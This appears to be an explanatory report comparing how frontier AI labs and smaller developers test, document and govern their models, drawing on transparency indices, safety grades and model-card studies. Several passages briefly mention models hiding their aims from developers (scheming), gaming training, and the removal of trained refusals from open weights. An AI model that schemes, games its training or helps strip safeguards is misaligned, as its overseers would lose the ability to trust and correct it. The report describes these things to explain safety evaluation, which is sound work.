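# How safety practices differ between frontier AI labs and small model developers

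## Who counts as a frontier lab, and who as a small developer?

A frontier lab is a company whose best AI models are at or close to the highest capability available. A handful of companies fit this definition, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. Hundreds of other developers train or release models, including listed companies with a thousand employees, university groups, start-ups and individuals with a rented computer. A small developer is one that trains or substantially modifies models with far less money and staff than a frontier lab.

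Frontier labs and small developers differ in how they test their models, what they publish about them and how closely they monitor their use. Comparing the two groups requires deciding which developers belong in each. This is difficult because a company can be small by one measure and near the top by another.

### How developers make and release a model

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to continue a piece of text. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement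 learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, written FLOP. For pretraining, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that act on each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model that applies 40 billion parameters to each of 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold in Californian and New York law. Reinforcement learning comes on top.

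A developer may release a model with a model card, which describes the model's training, uses, limits and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 and meant it to run a page or two. Frontier labs now often write a much longer system card that covers the whole product. A safety framework concerns the company more than any one model. In it, the company publishes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it plans to do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks these plans into nine components, including the level of ability that would call for new protections, security for the weights, and the conditions under which the company would halt development.

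The developer also chooses whether to keep the model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or to publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A model with published weights is called open-weight.

Whether a developer releases a model's weights matters a great deal because safeguards come at two levels. Model-level safeguards are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include input and output filters, account checks and monitoring. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals without the system-level safeguards, and can then remove the refusals, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

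Most developers who modify an existing model mean no harm. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically adapts a model to a language, a trade or a company's own documents. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. As a result, one organisation may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may run it for the public, and each has different means of preventing harm.

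### Four measures of size

Size can mean staff, revenue, training compute, or capability relative to the best models of the day.

The number of staff affects how many people a developer can spare for testing and monitoring. Revenue is useful because auditors check it, but an AI company often relies on investors' money and spends several times what it earns, so revenue may be a poor measure of what it can afford.

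Training compute appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before a model exists, but it has become a poor proxy for capability. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. The forum writer backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter replied that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Even so, 10^26 FLOP is a poor threshold for identifying frontier models, because some models that advanced the frontier fell below it.

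A developer that owns a lot of hardware doesn't necessarily use much of it on one model. The research institute Epoch AI counts xAI and Meta's AI lab among the best-resourced frontier developers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But in September 2026, the leading scores on its capability index, reported in *Data Insights*, were 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

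Capability is the criterion most closely tied to harm. If a model cannot help with a cyberattack, the size of its developer makes little difference to that risk. But capability is hard to measure, and ranking models against the leaders can mislead, because a model six months behind the frontier can do roughly what the best models could do six months ago, including whatever worried their developers at the time.

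### Z.ai by each measure

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, shows how far these measures can diverge. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold in California and New York law.

Z.ai's own accounts, published under its registered name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology, show a firm that is small by sales but not especially small by spending. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports revenue of RMB724 million, 1,094 permanent employees and a loss of RMB4.7 billion. Research and development cost RMB3.18 billion, or about $460 million at the exchange rate that CAISI's figure implies, which is more than four times revenue.

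Z.ai ranks even higher on capability. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts Z.ai about six months behind the American frontier.

Training compute is the hardest of the four to determine from outside. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *市值暴涨10倍后，“大模型第一股”又憋了个大招* (2026) that the model underlying GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters. Pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens would reach 10^26 FLOP only if it used about 550 billion parameters for every token. Recent large models usually use only a small part of their parameters at a time, so GLM-5.2 very likely falls well below the legal threshold.

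Market value would be a poor fifth measure, because a rule that tied safety duties to it could have changed Z.ai's duties several times in 2026. CAISI puts the company's value at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reports that it passed HK$1 trillion, or roughly $128 billion, on 22 June. By mid-July it was down to $65 billion, according to CAISI. *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that the shares were trading at HK$350.4 on 27 November. The company's monthly return to the stock exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists about 488 million shares, including unlisted ones, which were worth some $22 billion at that price.

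Z.ai took in CNY954 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* reports that in September the company arranged about $5 billion of new financing and forecast annual recurring revenue of $3 billion by the end of the year. Annual recurring revenue is a projection of current subscriptions over a year, not money received. If the forecast is close to right, Z.ai will soon no longer be small by revenue, the one measure on which it clearly was.

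According to the accounts, nearly three-quarters of Z.ai's revenue in 2025 came from models that it installed on customers' own machines, where filters on Z.ai's servers would do nothing. Yicai Global reports that the share fell to 14% in the first half of 2026 because sales of hosted access had grown so fast. Z.ai can therefore probably monitor much more of its paying customers' use than it could a year earlier, though anyone can still download the open weights and run them unobserved.

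### Five groups of developer

Sorting developers first by what their models can do, and only then by money, gives five groups. The borders are rough.

Frontier labs come first, and in late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the clear members.

Near-frontier developers are those whose best model trails the frontier by months, whatever their staff or revenue. This group includes Z.ai, whose newest model is GLM-5.4. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model was available to subscribers by 23 November. The group also includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), all of which 凤凰网 named in August as near the top of several AI tests. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and clearly not a small developer. Meta and xAI are harder to classify. They have computing resources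 to match those of frontier labs, but on capability they probably fit best in this group.

Commercial developers such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are well behind the frontier. They sell models that compete on price, privacy or fit to a particular customer. Some companies in this group are large by ordinary standards, such as Naver, a major South Korean internet company.

University and nonprofit labs train models mainly for research or as a public resource. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models in late 2025, and the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus the same year. Both projects published their training data and code along with the weights, which commercial developers rarely do.

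The last group only fine-tunes models that others have trained. It includes companies that adapt an open-weight model for their own product, research collectives, and a very large number of individuals who upload their versions to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Nous Research, for example, built its largest Hermes 4 model in 2025 on the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1. These developers inherit most of their model's capability from the original. Two people who fine-tune Z.ai's GLM-5.2 have a near-frontier model with none of Z.ai's staff or money. A single scale from small to large therefore can't describe both a developer's resources and its model's capability.

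In much of the public evidence, developer size is also hard to separate from country and release policy. The best-known near-frontier developers are mostly Chinese and have tended to publish their weights, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed. A reported gap between "large" and "small" developers may therefore be a difference between countries, or between open and closed release, instead.

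### What outsiders can see

Nearly everything outsiders know about safety practices comes from what developers choose to publish. The most extensive comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators, but the Institute finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, Z.ai has no published safety framework, yet the Index credits it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for handling threats from models it uses internally.

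A framework or a system card is a company's description of itself, so it doesn't prove that the company does what it describes. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Even an evaluator with close access to a lab may not be able to publish all its evidence. The independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the evidence for them on trust. Anthropic itself says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see inside AI labs.

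Because GLM-5.2 has open weights, CAISI could download the model and test it on its own servers without Z.ai's permission. But it did not test the service that Z.ai sells, and it warns that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. For the American models in its safeguard tests, CAISI used the publicly available configuration, with system-level protections switched on. Comparing the two sets of results is therefore a fairer way to judge what a downloaded model will do than to judge Z.ai's whole operation.

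Comparisons of safety practices also depend on which companies are included. The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, largely from a public leaderboard of model performance and evidence of continued investment, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered its survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, so failing to respond doesn't necessarily mean a company has a small budget. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, but only ones that have published a safety plan, so it can't be used to estimate how many smaller developers lack one. It does include the coding start-up Magic alongside Microsoft and Amazon, which shows that a company doesn't have to be very large to write such a plan.

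There is much less public evidence about developers below that level. University labs, minor commercial developers and fine-tuners are not among the Index's nine or the twelve. For a two-person team that fine-tunes a model and uploads it, the only public evidence may be what the team wrote on the download page.

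## What do developers of different sizes publish about a model?

Large developers can more easily pay for good documentation. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) point out in *AI Transparency Atlas* that it takes dedicated teams to run safety evaluations, track where data came from and keep up with each new version.

But a big developer may also have more to lose by publishing. Wan, Klyman and colleagues argue in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that a company that spends heavily on computing may want to keep the details from competitors. They add that reporting a model's risks could make a company easier to sue.

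Larger developers could plausibly publish more or less than smaller ones, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much more about safety testing than most developers, but almost nothing about training data or compute. A few small companies publish more overall than either. Near-frontier developers as a group disclose the least about safety, although some are among the world's largest companies.

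### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. For the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release.

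A company earns a point for disclosing something, whatever the disclosure reveals. Alarming test results count as much as reassuring ones.

Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent the scores to the companies, whose corrections and additions raised their scores by an average of almost ten points.

The mean score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had made many indicators stricter, so the fall doesn't show how much companies' behaviour changed. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

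Two start-ups came closest to IBM. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, scored between 72 and 74, based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. AI21 Labs, from Israel, scored 66. Anthropic scored highest among the frontier labs, with 46. But small companies were also near the bottom. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last, and Mistral scored only slightly higher.

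IBM is hard to classify by size because it is a huge company but submitted a model that was cheap to build. IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million in total, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7–8 million. No other company in the Index disclosed a cost. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models are thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it. Developers may have less to protect when a competitor could match their model for $10 million.

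### Open weights, country and customers

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, splits the 13 companies in three ways. The averages below are approximate and derived from the published company and group scores.

| Split | Higher-scoring group | Average | Other companies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 with open weights | 50 | 8 with closed weights | 35 |
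| Country | 9 American | 43 | 4 from elsewhere | 35 |
| Customers | 4 selling mainly to businesses | 68 | 9 others | 28 |

The advantage of open-weight developers comes entirely from IBM and AI21. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, which is below the average for closed developers. A developer's country makes less difference than its release policy, and the two lowest scorers are both American.

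What a developer publishes depends most on who its customers are. IBM, AI21, Writer and Amazon sell mainly to businesses, and they earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other resources. A business that builds a product on someone else's model has good reason to ask what went into it. But one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency did not suit a firm that sells to enterprises.

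The scoring rules may also help companies that sell to other businesses. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming who holds it. IBM and Writer both say they lack information from their customers about how people use their models. So Writer's full marks for usage data don't necessarily mean that an outsider can find out how people use its model.

Taking part in the Index probably also raises a company's score. Of the 23 companies contacted, seven wrote their own reports, including the top three. For six others, including the bottom three, the Index compiled public information. AI21 gained 19 points in the correction stage alone. Without them it would have scored 47, about the same as Anthropic's final score.

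Z.ai didn't reply to the invitation, and Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy. The Index excludes universities and nonprofits. AI21 and Writer show that a small company can disclose a great deal, but they volunteered and may be unlike other small companies.

### Disclosures about safety

A total score mixes water consumption with tests for dangerous behaviour. Converting the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for each topic back into points separates the two kinds of disclosure:

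| Company | Type of developer | Data and computing (of 26) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) | Monitoring after release (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Google | Frontier lab | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Near-frontier | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | Near-frontier | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Near-frontier | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Near-frontier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
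| Writer | Smaller commercial | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| AI21 | Smaller commercial | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral | Smaller commercial | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Midjourney | Smaller commercial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | Large, behind the frontier | 26 | 9 | 7 |
| Amazon | Large, behind the frontier | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI did much better on risks and safeguards than they did overall. Only they, IBM and AI21 tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Google did worse, scoring half as many points as AI21.

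The four near-frontier developers together earned 3 of a possible 40 points on risks and safeguards, while the four smaller companies earned 11. Meta and Alibaba can afford to write down what they tested, so lack of money can't be the main explanation for the near-frontier group's low score. The gap is worrying because near-frontier models can generally do more harm than the models of smaller companies like Writer.

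These counts cover models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and some developers have changed their practice since. The indicators are also yes-or-no, so a long report on a dozen risks can earn the same point as a short one on two or three.

### A study that ranks the largest developers highest

Mamirov and colleagues come much closer to supporting the claim that bigger developers disclose more. They scored 50 models on a 100-point checklist, with 45 points for safety evaluations and critical risks. A search tool collected public documents about each model, and three language models classified each checklist item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, by majority vote. Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI scored around 80%, while smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%.

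These results conflict with the Index, which ranks xAI joint last. This may be partly because xAI improved. The Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documents for the later Grok 4.1 and found a good deal about refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses.

That can't explain Meta's result, because both studies looked at Llama 4. Wan and colleagues gave Meta one point out of ten for risks and safeguards, so the difference must come largely from the method. The Index gives points for specific things, such as evaluation results published at release. A language model reading search results may give credit more easily. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent and found that it often turned up useful documents they had missed, but also irrelevant material that looked relevant, and it took an expert to tell them apart.

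The checklist also favours developers of powerful general-purpose models. It sets aside ten points for tests of cyber risk and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. A developer of a modest vision model loses those points even if such tests would serve no purpose. For these reasons, the 80% figure is weak evidence that large developers are more open.

Mamirov and colleagues' findings about missing topics are more persuasive because they don't depend on ranking companies. Across the 50 models, out of 200 possible points on each topic, developers lost 148 for missing information on deceptive behaviour, 124 on false statements that a model presents as fact, and 116 on child safety.

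### Model cards on Hugging Face

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85% named a licence, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and only 21.2% had a use policy.

Chae and colleagues assessed the cards' safety content by searching for words that they took from a risk guide by the US standards agency NIST and sorted into twelve topics. Information security came up in the cards of 288 models, CBRN hazards in 256 and bias in 183.

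These figures almost certainly overstate how many cards discuss the risks. The keyword list for CBRN includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities counts as discussing CBRN risks. The same word counts towards information security, which may help explain why these two topics rank highest. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, even in instructions for setting up a Python environment. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content, though on a model card it usually describes training data.

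A keyword count also can't distinguish a developer who tested for malware from one who mentions malware in a disclaimer. It is more reliable for showing that a subject is missing. If 256 cards contain a word from the CBRN list, the other 244 models have no card that mentions chemical, biological or nuclear hazards in English. Some of their developers may have covered the subject in a separate technical report, which a search of the cards would miss.

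Chae and colleagues then checked whether more popular models had more safety-related words on their cards. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. This leaves open whether developer size matters, because downloads don't measure it. A model may be popular because it runs on a laptop, or because other software downloads it automatically. All 500 models are also popular by Hugging Face's standards, so the result may not hold for the far larger number that hardly anyone downloads.

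The number of listed words in a model's card depended much more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. All three companies are very large, so the difference probably reflects their habits more than their budgets. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so Alibaba's habits had a large effect on the overall percentages.

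Mamirov and colleagues took a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and judged how fully each covered 11 topics. More than 90% included the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing it required. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, but often only superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, which would make it hard to find equivalent sections when comparing several models.

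### Use policies and licences

A use policy lists what people may not do with a model. It is among the quickest safety documents to produce, because a developer can adapt an existing one in an afternoon. All 13 companies in the Index published which uses they permit and prohibit. Chae and colleagues found a policy for only 106 of the 500 models on Hugging Face.

The 21% figure depends partly on how Chae and colleagues counted. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but they left it out because neither the model cards nor the licence terms mention it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems reasonable, since someone who downloads a Qwen model and reads the card wouldn't learn that the policy exists.

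Most of the models with a use policy had it as part of a custom licence, such as the one Meta wrote for Llama. Developers who fine-tune Llama have to pass on the licence's terms, so Meta may have written the use policy on a small developer's model card, and readers may learn little about that developer from it.

Permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT covered 61.4% of the 500 models. These licences grant broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate policy therefore cannot take some of those rights back. They also doubt that policies on a linked web page bind anyone, because US courts have been sceptical of terms that a user never actively accepted. Even a valid policy is hard to enforce once people have downloaded the model.

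A company that hosts its own model can at least close the account of a user who breaks its use policy. Anthropic was the only company in the Index to earn every point for its use policy. Earning every point required publishing statistics on enforcement.

### Image and video generators

In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked whether public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators covered child safety. They chose the generators from popular rankings and looked for evaluations concerning children, explicit sexual content and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

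Nine of the 14 had a public model card or system card. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 covered all three subjects. OpenAI's card for DALL-E 3 covered explicit content, and the remaining six cards, including those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, covered none of the three.

Whether a developer publishes a card seems to depend partly on its size. Four of the five generators without one came from fairly small companies: Midjourney, Runway, Pika and Luma. The fifth was xAI's Grok Imagine. But Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which are also small, had published cards for SDXL and FLUX.1. Apart from OpenAI's, the cards added little to what a reader could learn about child safety.

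Kale and colleagues stress that a developer may have safeguards without documenting them. Testing for such images is also unusually hard because deliberately generating them is illegal in the United States, even for a developer checking its own model. Some developers test related but legal concepts, and others avoid the subject entirely. A developer could still describe how it filtered its training data, though Kale and colleagues warn that detailed disclosures can help offenders find the models with the weakest protection.

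### Three models compared item by item

Anthropic's Claude 4, DeepSeek's R1 and the academic K2-Horizon models show how differently a frontier lab, a near-frontier developer and a university can document a release. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models from an institute at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The table's entries for Claude 4 and R1 come from Wan and colleagues. Both models are well over a year older than K2-Horizon, so the table is more useful for comparing styles of disclosure than for judging who is ahead today.

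| Item | Claude 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed | Open | Open, with 380 checkpoints saved during training |
| Training data | A little on how Anthropic acquired it; nothing on size or composition | Size, and little else | 21.6 terabytes available to download |
| Computing | Nothing | Hardware, provider, duration and division among teams | Training logs, token counts and durations |
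| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Risk tests published at release | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside risk testers | Named | Not named | The safety section describes the team's own tests |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Yes | No | Refusal rates, with a list of weak areas |
| Rules for use | Policy with enforcement statistics | Permitted and prohibited uses | Apache 2.0 licence |

Which release is most transparent depends on what the reader needs. A researcher can trace an unwanted behavior back to the training data with K2-Horizon, but has almost no information for doing so with Claude. A company choosing a model for its customers would probably learn more from Anthropic about severe risks and outside testing. R1 came with open weights but the least safety information of the three.

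Later system cards from frontier labs cover more topics. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents from five leading developers and describe Anthropic's, for Claude 4.5, as the most detailed. Anthropic's documents cover simulated cyberattacks, attempts to game the training process and evaluations tied to the company's safety framework. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including biological risk assessments and red-teaming by several outside organisations.

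The K2 Team's safety section is more candid than many company documents. The team reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was safer on malicious tasks in its tests of agents, and it advises against letting any K2-Horizon model work unattended with broad permissions. But it says its evaluations do not cover CBRN uplift, deception or persuasion.

That omission matters because the largest K2-Horizon model is capable and anyone can download it. The model beats or rivals GLM-5.2 and other strong open-weight models on most of the team's coding and agent benchmarks, even though its pretraining took only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP (23.6 billion active parameters per token and 15.1 trillion tokens), a fiftieth of the California and New York threshold. Its documentation is otherwise exceptionally open, but it does not address whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

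## Who tests for dangerous abilities, and who has a published plan for acting on the results?

Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is harder than testing whether it can write code, because nobody can run the real experiment. A developer has to infer the danger from safer tests and then decide how much is acceptable. The frontier labs have broadly similar procedures for this, but many other developers publish neither a procedure nor any results.

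### How a frontier lab tests a model before release

A lab starts with a threat model, a plausible path from someone using the AI to a catastrophe. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta's framework, for example, includes a scenario in which small groups with little skill use a model to carry out complex laboratory procedures. The lab then works out which abilities the model would have to supply for such a plan to succeed.

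The lab also sets a threshold, ideally long before it has results, because a company with a finished model to sell will be tempted to find any result acceptable. OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the work without human help.

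The tests have to bring out the most a model can do, which developers call capability elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test of its knowledge, but someone may later find a way around the refusals. The leading labs therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the trained refusals, and connect the model to software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Without these steps, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't do enough to bring it out.

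Labs usually combine several kinds of test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic used the LAB-Bench set of biology research questions, tested whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and ran uplift trials with novices. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, when they have the model. A question set is quick to run, but a model that knows the answers may still be of little use to someone working in a lab. Uplift trials come much closer to measuring what the thresholds describe, but they are far more expensive.

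Outside testers may then examine the model, though their independence and timing vary. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of theirs. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, and that the testers finished after a period of broad use inside the company. If the model had been dangerous to use internally, the tests would have finished too late to prevent that use.

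Finally, someone has to compare the results with the threshold and decide what to do. At OpenAI, staff report the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that makes recommendations. The company's leaders make the decision, which they can do without the group, and the board can reverse it. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

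These results can change how a developer releases a model. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. The Institute counts Mythos among the systems that their own developers thought too consequential to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with additional safeguards.

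### Nine companies' grades for testing and planning

The Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 is the broadest attempt to judge how well companies carry out these steps. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains each expert knew best, and the Institute averaged the grades.

The risk assessment domain covers dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, outside testing, independent review of the company's own tests, and rewards for people who report faults. The safety frameworks domain covers how a company plans to identify, measure, treat and govern risks. The overall score also covers four other domains, including governance. A score of 4.0 is an A, and 2.0 is a C.

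| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

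The three frontier labs are well ahead of everyone else on testing. Reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for automated research and for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. Meta had done more testing than before but left out manipulation. xAI had published no data on automated AI research, and one reviewer complained of "gaping holes". The other four companies gave reviewers little or nothing to assess.

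As with published safety information, the frontier labs do better than the developers some months behind them, and money does not explain the difference. Alibaba got an F for risk assessment, the same grade as Mistral, and xAI did only slightly better.

Even the frontier labs skip important steps. None of the nine companies ran an uplift trial on the flagship model the Institute considered, although Anthropic had run trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost none obtained a genuinely independent review of its own tests. A C+ for testing therefore means a company has a serious process with large gaps.

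### How far to trust the grades

Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. The difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is meaningless, but the difference between Anthropic and Mistral is too large for the weighting to explain.

The Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Its choice of indicators reflects this. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing an October 2025 statement supporting a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and on another for answering the Institute's own survey. Both indicators are in the information sharing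 domain, so they affect the overall score but not the grades for testing and frameworks.

Mistral and DeepSeek had published almost no tests for dangerous abilities, and a reviewer with quite different opinions from this panel's would have found the same. A panel like this may grade every company harshly, and it may favor companies whose leaders talk about catastrophic risk.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, because the businesses that download them can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about measures such as output filters, which a developer cannot impose on someone else's computer, but it is a much weaker defence of not testing. If anything, an open-weight developer has more reason to test before release, because it can't take the weights back if it later discovers a danger, whereas a company that hosts its model can still add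 protections.

The Index also can't show what small developers do, because it has none. Even Mistral has raised billions of euros.

### Testing in private

A company may test without telling anyone. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, nine of which had results available by launch.

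The percentage somewhat overstates the problem. Nine companies can't have released 857 major models in under six years, so most of these must be minor versions or narrow tools, and many are so old that testing them for dangerous abilities would have been pointless. Still, nine results at launch is very few for companies that include most of the leading near-frontier developers.

Some companies probably test without publishing the results. Digitimes relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without revealing its scope or timing. Experts told the outlet that Chinese companies keep such information private because the authorities are watchful and bad news could damage market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs an AI governance nonprofit in Singapore, said that American labs, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to support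 their fundraising.

An American lab and a Chinese lab could therefore run similar tests and have opposite reasons for publishing them. An F for risk assessment is strong evidence that a company has published very little, but weaker evidence that it has tested very little.

### Who has published a framework?

It is much easier to check whether a company has a plan for acting on test results than whether it tests privately, because companies have promised to publish their plans. Sixteen made this promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements* found that twelve companies had published a plan by December 2025. These included Cohere, Naver, Magic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi.

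*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published one. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. It gave Alibaba and Z.ai a D- instead of an F partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

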